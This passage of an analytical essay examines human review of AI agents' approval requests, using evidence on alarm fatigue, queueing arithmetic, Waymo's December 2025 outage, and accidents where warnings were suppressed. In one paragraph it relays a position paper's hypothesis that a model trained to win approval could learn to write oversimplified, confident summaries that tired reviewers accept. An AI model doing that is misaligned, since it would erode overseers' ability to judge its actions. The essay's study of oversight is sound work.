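|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

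In intensive care, the median response time was ten times longer after 80 or more nonactionable alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median barely changed, but the cutoff for the slowest quarter of responses rose from about 18 minutes to nearly an hour. An operator who tracked only the median would have missed the slowdown on the ward.

Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would a heavy workload. Sicker children set off more alarms and also need more care, which keeps the nurse busy elsewhere. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, and Bonafide and colleagues called for a larger one that could.

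A follow-up study at the same hospital covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The typical response took 3.5 minutes when the nurse had one patient and 10.6 minutes when the nurse had more than two. Nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Nurses also responded about twice as fast if the same patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention.

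These results fit expectation better than habituation. Nurses responded according to how likely an alarm was to matter, and Bonafide and colleagues suggest that they judged this intuitively. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or about one in 235, needed action. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses reached patients whose alarms needed action in under a minute on average, which suggests that they were good at predicting which alarms were important. But that average covers at most 50 alarms, so it could easily hide a rare and disastrous delay.

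Nurses also became slightly slower with each hour of the shift, which suggests some tiredness. This slowdown would matter for approval requests too, but it depends on time at work, so cutting the number of alarms might not remove it.

An unanswered alarm isn't necessarily a missed danger. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses on a children's ward did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they saw no need for further assessment or treatment. The study itself, *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), concludes that nurses rely on clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond. A nurse may have just seen the child kick off a sensor, whereas a developer looking at an unfamiliar command often has no such context.

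A large Swedish study found that higher alarm volume only slightly slowed staff in confirming high-severity alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and low-severity ones within 132 seconds. The typical time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour when the alarm was high-severity, and for every 4.8 extra when it was low-severity. With 250 more alarms an hour, roughly the difference between a quiet and a busy time of day, staff would take about 2 seconds longer to confirm a high-severity alarm and 52 seconds longer to confirm a low-severity one.

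The staff seem to have kept up their response to the most important alarms. But the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were true, and pressing a button to confirm an alarm doesn't prove that anyone checked the patient. More staff were also on duty when there were more alarms, which could have hidden part of the effect. In interviews, one nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf", and others worried that staff sometimes ignored them.

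Having a different sound for each level of severity may have helped these staff, but approval prompts usually lack any similar signal. When a coding agent uses the same grey box to ask about a test command and a database deletion, the box's appearance doesn't help the user prioritize.

### Rare targets, repeated reminders and familiar warnings

Laboratory experiments can hold workload constant, which hospitals can't. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed a much larger share of the targets when targets were rare. In signal detection terms, they became more reluctant to say a target was present, but their ability to recognize one did not decline. Telling them to be more careful did little, but short bursts of practice with frequent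 targets and immediate feedback helped.

If approval works the same way, rarity alone could make reviewers miss dangers, even if they are well rested and get few requests. Cutting the number of requests would then help them catch dangers only if it raised precision. Removing 900 harmless requests from the imaginary company's 1,009 would make real dangers about nine times as common among those left. Removing 90% of all requests at random would save reviewers time but leave dangers just as rare. However, the two tasks differ in that someone searching an image knows what a target looks like, while a developer may not recognize a dangerous command.

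Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used clinicians' records to test two possible reasons for ignoring on-screen drug alerts and reminders. Cognitive overload would lead clinicians with more work, or more complicated work, to accept fewer alerts, while desensitization would make acceptance fall as they kept seeing the same alert. Clinicians did accept fewer alerts when they received more of them, especially repeats about the same patient. But workload by itself had no clear effect, and neither did months of exposure to a newly introduced alert. A repeat about the same patient rarely tells the clinician anything new, so ignoring it is often sensible. The closest equivalent for a coding agent is a request that the user has already answered.

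The evidence for habituation is stronger for security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to computer warnings over a working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a field experiment over several weeks, phone users also became less likely to heed warnings about apps' permissions. In both experiments, warnings lost less of their effect when their appearance varied. That points to habituation, because a new border or color gives no information about how likely the danger is.

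How fatigued reviewers feel is a poor guide to whether they are missing real dangers. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they didn't rely on the alerts. Similarly, a developer who has stopped reading permission prompts may not feel fatigued by them.

### Making requests more demanding

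If people approve without reading, an operator can send fewer requests or make each one harder to approve without thought. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for both in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They describe approval fatigue as one part of a larger problem, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an automated system get less practice at the task, so over months they become worse at judging the system's work. In signal detection terms, this is a loss of discrimination, which a short rest wouldn't restore. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers already take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

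Their main remedy for the moment of decision is "strategic friction", which makes the user think before the agent goes ahead. A reviewer might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, to avoid being swayed by it. At high-stakes moments, the system might prompt the reviewer to state what assumption the approval rests on, or offer several options instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. For example, a developer using a coding agent could say which folders a cleanup may touch before seeing the delete command, which would make it easier to notice if the command reached outside them.

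Friction takes time, so Mitchell and colleagues pair it with fewer requests. A question that added one minute to each of the imaginary company's 1,009 daily flags would add about 17 hours of review a day. With 109 flags, it would add less than two. They recommend reducing requests by setting limits within which an agent can act without approval, and by grouping related actions so that a person reviews a whole unit of work at once. Grouping suits edits that the user can undo, but not actions such as deleting a database or leaking a password, because the review would come after the damage.

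People also tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If friction doubled the reviewers' catch rate but led half the users to bypass the prompts, the system would stop no more dangers than before. A question that appears every time may also become routine, and users will learn to type the shortest accepted answer.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while a plan is already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Theirs is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites for declining skill comes from self-reports or from people who write and learn with AI. It is still an open question whether months of approving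 an agent's actions lower a reviewer's catch rate, and whether friction raises it.

They also warn that careless approvals may affect the agent. If a developer trains a model to win approval, the model may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that a tired reviewer accepts. The next version's requests would then be harder to judge, even if they were no more frequent. They present this loop as a possibility, not as something observed in a deployed agent. If it does occur, a test that keeps the wording of requests fixed will underestimate the damage that frequent requests do over time.

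### A trial that would separate the causes

To find out whether frequent requests cause missed dangers, researchers would have to randomly assign how often developers receive requests. They could recruit developers who work on their own projects and agree to occasional unannounced tests. Each test would show a dangerous command that fits the project, such as one that deletes a folder the developer uses. As in Anthropic's study, the test would change only the text on the screen. An automated reviewer would block any real dangers that a developer approved.

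Three groups would be enough to separate the number of requests from the rarity of danger.

| Group | Requests per day | Planted dangers per five-day week | Share of requests with a planted danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few requests | 10 | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| Many requests, danger rarer | 50 | 1 | 1 in 250 |
| Many requests, danger equally common | 50 | 5 | 1 in 50 |

If volume wears people down, both groups with 50 requests should do worse than the group with 10. If expectation is the cause, only the middle group should do worse. The researchers could also change the prompt's appearance for a random half of each group to test for habituation, and place the dangers at random times of day to test for tiredness. They would also have to record refusals of harmless requests to distinguish reluctance to approve from poor discrimination. Developers who switched off the prompts would still be counted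 in their assigned group, because frequent requests might do harm partly by driving people to bypass the system.

With about 105 planted dangers per group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one Anthropic reports, from 17% to 5%, at the usual standard of statistical significance. To have the same chance of detecting a drop from 17% to 12%, it would need about 780 per group. If each developer sees one planted danger a week, that requires 195 developers per group for four weeks, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

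The smaller drop would still be worth finding. If 50 requests a day lowered the reviewers' catch rate from 17% to 12%, asking that often would catch more real dangers overall only if it raised the detector's catch rate by more than about 42%, for example from 60% to above 85%. An operator can measure the detector's gain without involving reviewers, but needs a trial like this one to measure the drop in the reviewers' catch rate.

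## When does a review queue fall behind?

Even a reviewer who never tires can answer too late. Whether a team keeps up depends mainly on its utilisation, the share of its working time that requests take up:

utilisation = arrival rate × review time ÷ number of reviewers.

One reviewer who gets 10 requests an hour and spends 3 minutes (0.05 hours) on each has a utilisation of 10 × 0.05 ÷ 1, or 50%. At 20 requests an hour, utilisation reaches 100%.

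Queues form well before that point because requests don't arrive at even intervals. A reviewer may have nothing to do for ten minutes and then get four requests at once, and can't use the idle minutes afterwards. The busier the reviewer, the fewer gaps there are in which to catch up. With one reviewer, an average review time *t* and a utilisation *u*, the average wait before a review begins is

*t* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

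The table applies this to 3-minute reviews and adds a team of ten who share one queue, using the standard formula for several reviewers.

| Utilisation | One reviewer: requests per hour | Average wait | Ten reviewers: requests per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3 min | 100 | 1 sec |
| 75% | 15 | 9 min | 150 | 22 sec |
| 90% | 18 | 27 min | 180 | 2 min |
| 95% | 19 | 57 min | 190 | 5 min |
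| 100% | 20 | grows without limit | 200 | grows without limit |

If a single reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour, an increase from 18 to 19 adds less than 6% to the work but more than doubles the average wait. Waits are much shorter when ten reviewers share a queue at the same utilisation, because one of them usually becomes free soon. But short waits can hide how close a large team is to its limit. With 70 reviewers at 90% utilisation, the average wait would be less than ten seconds. If requests then doubled for an hour, about 1,120 would pile up, and the next request would wait 48 minutes.

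These averages assume that requests arrive independently, at a rate that stays constant for a long time. They also assume that reviewers never rush, and that many reviews are short and a few are long. This variation in review times strongly affects the wait. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the average wait at 18 requests an hour would be 13.5 minutes instead of 27. If nine reviews in ten took 1 minute and the tenth took 21, the average review would still take 3 minutes, but the average wait would be over an hour.

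### When one cause sends many requests

The assumption that requests arrive independently fails when a single event prompts many of them. Suppose one reviewer gets 60 requests in an eight-hour day and needs three hours to handle them all. Utilisation is 37.5%, and the formula gives an average wait of under 2 minutes. If a server failure makes 60 agents ask for help at the same moment, the day's utilisation is still 37.5%, but the average wait is 88 minutes and the last agent waits almost three hours.

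Spare capacity also determines how long the trouble lasts. While the reviewer works through the backlog, ordinary requests keep arriving, so

time to catch up = backlog × review time ÷ (number of reviewers × (1 − utilisation)),

where utilisation is the level on an ordinary day. A reviewer who is normally 50% busy would need 6 hours to absorb 60 extra requests, and one who is normally 90% busy would need 30 hours. An operator that cuts staff until everyone is busy may see only slightly longer waits on ordinary days, but it gives up most of its ability to recover from a bad one.

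### The Waymo outage of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless robotaxis can send questions to remote assistance agents, who advise the cars but do not steer them. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, though, a car asked an agent to confirm that it could proceed. This check was a blocking gate, so the car stayed where it was until someone replied.

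The city's account comes from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | The first signals go dark. For some hours, the cars cross them without notable trouble. | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. | SFMTA |
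| about 3 PM | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power. | Waymo |
| about 5 PM | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed their usual number, and replies slow down. | Waymo |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes. | SFMTA |
| 5:43 PM | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold at 5:53. | SFMTA |
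| about 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars. | Waymo |
| 6–8 PM | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars. | SFMTA |

The system kept up for about five hours, then fell behind within an hour. Suspending the service stopped new trips, but cars already out still had to reach a depot or find somewhere to park, and some probably met more dark traffic signals on the way. Waymo's incident manager told city supervisors in March that the company had not paused immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

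Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops, an average of nearly two per car. The regulator defines a stop as at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. The filing counts stops, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or another driver's erratic behavior, so the count overstates how often a car waited too long for an agent at a dark signal. It also leaves out waits of under two minutes and gives a three-minute stop the same weight as a forty-minute one. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so few cars needed towing, but that figure doesn't measure how long the others stood still. Together the stops lasted at least 53 hours.

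Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published the following week, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Most crossings evidently went smoothly, but with that many crossings, even a small share that raise questions can fill a queue. If one in ten had prompted a question, agents would have had about 700 more to answer, many of them within a few hours.

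The backlog may not be the whole explanation. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that cars lost contact with the company when the cellular network failed. In its filing, Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. If cars did lose contact, extra agents could not have helped them while they were disconnected.

### Blocked streets and a second queue

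SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services. Seven described Waymo cars blocking public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. City staff moved cars in at least four incidents, whereas Waymo knew of only two in which first responders had moved its cars. SFMTA expects that its figures are too low, because staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to write reports.

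The backlog of confirmation requests can't explain all of these incidents. Firefighters encountered the car at the substation more than two hours before requests surged. The other two cars delayed the ambulance and blocked the fire crew after the surge, but SFMTA doesn't establish why either car had stopped.

First responders who wanted a car moved had to wait in a separate queue. Between about 3 PM and 8 PM, the city's emergency dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's first responder hotline, and they were on hold for most of that time. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive directly.

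Those 31 calls add up to only about half of the five hours, even including the time on hold, and would have taken far less without the wait. Some calls surely overlapped, and other responders may have been using the same line, but a few staff who answered only the city's dispatchers could have handled most of this load. A separate queue for urgent callers needs few staff because there are so few of these callers, and it protects them when the main queue overflows.

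Even so, the power cut made both queues grow at the same time. An operator that plans to move staff from one queue to the other in an emergency may have none to spare.

A blocking gate normally fails safely because a waiting action does no harm, but a car waiting in an intersection can be dangerous. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes a car that reaches a safe stopping place while it awaits help from one that pauses in a lane of traffic. When a car pauses in a lane, the delay is itself a danger, so the operator has to count it as a drawback of asking for help.

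Waiting can also create more work, because a stopped car holds up traffic, including other robotaxis that may then ask for help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images from that night. He speculates that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. An agent who answers the oldest request first may tell a car to go while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer.

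### How many people the surge needed

Waymo has not published how many confirmation requests there were, how long cars waited for replies or how many agents were working that night. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a later figure of about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that about half of them worked in the Philippines, and the 70 include a specialist team in the United States that responds to crashes.

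With that staffing, Waymo's ability to handle the outage would have depended on how long each question took to answer and how many agents could be spared from the rest of the fleet. The table shows how long the agents would have taken to answer every question if all 829 cars had sent one at the same moment.

| Agents free to answer | 30 seconds per question | 3 minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
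| 70 | 6 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 10 | 41 minutes | 4 hours 9 minutes |

None of these times is an estimate for the real night, because the cars didn't all ask at once and some asked more than once. The times show that the figure of 70 means little on its own, since the same staff could be nearly adequate or far too small, depending on two numbers that Waymo hasn't disclosed.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports. Backup staff would help in many kinds of emergency, but Waymo would need about 207 available agents, three times its whole worldwide shift, to answer a 30-second question from each of 829 cars within two minutes. Most would be idle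 on an ordinary day unless the company could call in trained staff from other jobs within minutes.

### Removing the question

Waymo's main fix was to reduce how often its cars request help. According to the filing, the company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told supervisors that in a regionwide outage, cars that meet dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

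When a surge of requests has one known cause, answering once for all of them costs much less than hiring more reviewers. Once a person establishes that the power is out, hundreds of self-driving cars no longer need to send separate requests about it. Unlike raising the escalation threshold simply because the queue is long, this gives the cars new information about why the traffic lights are dark. An operator of AI agents could do the same when a changed password makes every agent request the same access.

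The safety of dropping the check depends on how often agents refused requests, which Waymo hasn't published. Waymo says it introduced the check out of caution in its early days, when it had fewer cars. If agents almost always approved, the check delayed cars for little benefit. If they refused one request in a hundred, then in an outage with 700 requests, about seven cars would now cross that an agent would have held back.

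Remote agents make mistakes too, so a refusal may be wrong and an approval may not make a crossing any safer. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

The fix also covers only the kind of surge that Waymo has already seen. An earthquake could block roads, damage signals and break connections at once, and the cars might then need help with problems that a blackout map doesn't cover. On 4 July 2026, crowds came to San Francisco for fireworks and Waymo cars were again part of serious gridlock. The city's mayor wrote that manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly hadn't worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The article doesn't attribute the gridlock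 to the remote assistance queue, but it suggests that fixing one bottleneck doesn't prepare a fleet for other kinds of disruption.

### What regulators asked for

Waymo at first refused to tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later it volunteered the figures in its filing. At the supervisors' hearing in March, it still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity, SFCTA reports. Senator Markey also asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to answer.

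Companies have some reason to keep request counts private, since a competitor could use them to judge how well the cars drive alone. Waiting times reveal much less about the technology. A company could report how long its slowest 1% of requests waited during an outage without revealing how many requests there were.

California has since required autonomous vehicle companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and allowed emergency officials to order cars out of an area electronically, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*). The deadline covers the hotline queue, where a dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on one call,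 but it doesn't limit how long a car in an intersection may wait for an agent.

The CPUC asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved an expansion of its service in August. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff find Waymo's description of its procedures responsive to their request. San Diego's transit agency had cited the December outage in a protest, which staff ruled outside the scope of their review. Staff make no finding about the outage, and they leave the safety of cars on public roads to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

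Broader rules may still come, but a CPUC commissioner's September proposal, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), covers matters such as permit reinstatement and airports, not surges in remote assistance. Regulators have restricted Waymo on other grounds. In November the DMV ordered it off California's freeways after problems in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

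### A queue that nobody can pause

Overload can also be permanent and harder to see than a surge like Waymo's, which left cars standing in the street. In the United States, online platforms that find apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, a national tip line whose staff pass reports to the police. Software finds much of the material by matching files against known images, so a platform can send reports far faster than investigators can read them.

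The Stanford Internet Observatory's 2024 study of the tip line described investigators overwhelmed by the volume of reports and struggling to tell which to pursue first. Many reports had too little detail about the suspect or the offense. Automation could also make reports slower to handle, because police might need a warrant to open a file if the platform didn't indicate that one of its staff had viewed it. Such reports raise both the arrival rate and the review time in the utilisation formula.

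Putting urgent cases first helps only if investigators can recognize them. Suppose a police unit has 400 hours a week for 1,000 reports that take an hour each, and 20 of them concern a child in immediate danger. If investigators took reports at random, they would reach about 8 of the 20. If they first spent two minutes sorting each report, they would use about 33 hours and could then reach all 20, as long as the reports had enough detail to show which were urgent. But if 10 of the urgent reports looked like the non-urgent ones, the unit would reach the 10 it recognized and only about 4 of the other 10.

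Better reports could therefore save more children than faster reading would. But platforms write the reports, and the police have to do the extra work when details are missing. A platform risks a penalty if it fails to report material it knows about, but risks little by sending a needless report. An AI agent that sends a vague approval request creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because the reviewer has to spend time finding out what the request means.

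Waymo could also suspend its service as a last resort to reduce the number of new questions. The tip line has no such option, because abuse continues whether or not anyone is accepting reports. Unread reports are also less visible than a traffic jam, so the public may not notice a backlog that has lasted for years.

### What would show that a queue can survive a surge

When an operator publishes only its average response time, outsiders can see how its queue behaves on an ordinary day. They need several other figures to judge how it handles a surge, and most of those are missing for the Waymo outage.

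| Figure | Why it matters | Public for 20 December 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute, normally and at the peak | Shows how large the surge was | No |
| Review times, including the longest | Gives the capacity of each reviewer | No |
| Reviewers free to help, at the time of the surge | Gives the capacity of the team | No; about 70 worldwide two months later |
| Waiting times, including the slowest 1% | Shows the delays that an average hides | No; only the number of stops of two minutes or more |
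| Time until the backlog cleared | Shows how much spare capacity there was | No |
| Share of requests that reviewers refused | Helps to show what dropping the check would risk | No |

Figures from a past surge are of little use in predicting how staff would cope with a larger fleet or a different emergency, so the operator would also have to run drills. It could replay the requests from a real outage to the staff on an ordinary shift, then double the number of requests, and then repeat the exercise with half the staff unreachable. SFMTA wants companies to test their emergency plans with public agencies and to update those plans as their fleets grow. A joint drill would test the hotline and the queue of requests from the cars at the same time, as in December, when both failed together.

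The operator could then publish a claim that others can check. For example, a robotaxi company might state that if 800 cars ask for help within five minutes, 99% will get an answer within two minutes, the rest will already have pulled out of traffic, and the queue will return to normal within half an hour. It should also publish the share of requests that staff refused during the drill, because reviewers can meet almost any deadline by approving everything.

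## What gets missed when alarms are reduced?

Critics of heavy escalation want people to receive fewer requests, either by dropping the least useful ones or by giving most of them to an automated reviewer. Either approach may miss some real dangers. Auto mode's second stage cuts false alarms but misses 17% of dangerous actions, and Waymo reduced its cars' confirmation requests without publishing how often agents had refused them. Other fields have longer records. Alarm reductions in air traffic control and in a self-driving test car preceded fatal accidents, while two in medicine seem to have worked.

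### The low-altitude warning at Guam

Early on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 descended too soon on its approach to Guam and hit a hill about three miles from the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

Guam had a system meant to catch this mistake. The Minimum Safe Altitude Warning compares each plane's altitude with a map of the terrain. If a plane is too low or soon will be, the system alerts an air traffic controller, who can then have the pilots warned. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated why no alert sounded. According to its report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed the system in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles. Controllers came to see many of its alerts as a nuisance. In 1993 the FAA developed new software as a temporary fix, which suppressed every alert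 within 54 nautical miles. It went into use in February 1995.

That left a ring one mile wide, or about 3.6% of the original area, at the edge farthest from the airport. Planes fly lowest near an airport, so false alarms and real dangers both tend to occur there. The software removed nearly all the protection along with the false alarms. The FAA couldn't explain its specific reasons to investigators. It adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, then restored full coverage 17 days after the crash. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, less than one an hour.

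Investigators simulated the flight with the original settings and found that an alert would have sounded 64 seconds before impact. The approach controller would have had to relay it to the crew through the tower controller. The plane would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had started to climb 12 seconds before impact, so there were 52 seconds to relay the alert. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time. It named the crew's poor handling of the approach as the probable cause and the FAA's suppression of the warning as a contributing factor.

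An alert might not have saved the plane. The approach controller had stopped monitoring the flight, contrary to procedure, though a sound might have drawn his attention back. The crew also dismissed a warning from the plane's own equipment with the words "sink rate okay".

The FAA had several chances to correct the problem. In 1989 a USAir jet hit transmission cables near Kansas City, in a zone where the FAA had suppressed alerts for the same reason. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such zones small, and in October 1993 the FAA replied that it had issued guidance on this. Three months later it delivered the new software to Guam. FAA evaluators noticed the suppression there in July 1995 but listed it as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. A second evaluation, in April 1997, didn't mention the suppression.

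In Aspen, Colorado, where mountains caused many false alerts, the FAA took the warning out of service but told pilots, who could then at least avoid relying on it. At Guam, investigators couldn't find any such notice from the FAA.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary.

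Uber was concerned that its software would brake hard for hazards that didn't exist. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes Uber's solution, "action suppression". If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt increase in braking, the software held off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take control. If the hazard was still there and the car could avoid it within those limits, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

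| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman. The software classifies her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discards her earlier positions at each change. |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins the one-second delay, without alerting the operator. |
| about 1 | The operator looks back at the road. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow the car gradually. |
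| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away. |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph. |

Even without the delay, the car couldn't have stopped in time, because it was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began. By a rough calculation, braking from that moment as hard as Uber's limits allowed would have lowered the impact speed to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph under the looser limit on abrupt braking that Uber adopted after the crash. Recognizing the woman earlier would have made a bigger difference. In Uber's simulation, later software identified her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

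Uber relied on the operator to intervene during the delay. It had trained her on the system's limitations and told her to keep her hands near the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The training also covered pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. But the car gave no signal when the delay began, so she couldn't tell that the software had predicted a collision and was holding back the brakes. The alarm came a second later, when nobody could have reacted in time.

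The operator was also streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

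Other safeguards might have stopped the car, but Uber had removed them. Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. In those simulations, its braking avoided her in 17 cases and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left one person as the main protection against the delay.

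Uber phased out the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. But its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so this doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed.

### Fewer heart alarms in Boston

Before reducing alarms on a cardiac unit, researchers at Boston Medical Center used data on alarms and staff responses to identify the types that most often sounded before real emergencies, according to *Study* in Becker's Hospital Review. They made those alarms more urgent and reduced or removed alarms that reset themselves, which hadn't led to situations that needed action.

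The unit strengthened some alarms while cutting the total number. It widened the default heart rate limits, so a heart beating slightly too fast or too slowly no longer set off an alarm. It also changed heart rate alarms from "warnings", which didn't require a nurse to respond, to "crisis" alarms, which did, according to HealthExec's *Boston Medical Center innovation reduces alarm fatigue*. The unit added a sound to the alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, which had been only visual. Staff could also change the settings for individual patients.

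Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%* reports that audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967. Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* lists 24 beds in the unit, so alarms per bed fell from about 523 a day to 59. The hospital then extended the changes to its other medical and surgical units, where alarms fell from 1 million a week to 400,000.

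Becker's Hospital Review also reports no adverse events "attributed to the changes". To attribute harm to the changes, staff would have to notice that a patient had deteriorated and realize that an alarm would have sounded sooner under the old settings. Staff can easily overlook the absence of an alarm, so the finding depends heavily on how they looked for harm.

### What a clean record rules out

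Even if staff would have noticed every case of harm, a short period without any is weak evidence that a change is safe. Suppose each of *n* cases independently has a chance *p* of causing harm. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is an upper 95% bound, because a clean record would have less than a 5% chance if the true rate were any higher. For example, 1,000 cases without harm are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000. Similarly, a period with no harm is compatible with an average of up to three harmful events per period of that length.

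The Boston pilot lasted six weeks, according to PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*. Six weeks without harm would still be consistent with a rate of up to one harmful event every two weeks, or 26 a year on a single unit. Counting alarms instead of weeks would make the same record sound safer without changing the bound. The changes removed about 467,000 alarms in six weeks, so the bound would be one harmful event per 156,000 removed alarms, which is still three events in six weeks. If staff would notice only half of harmful events, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

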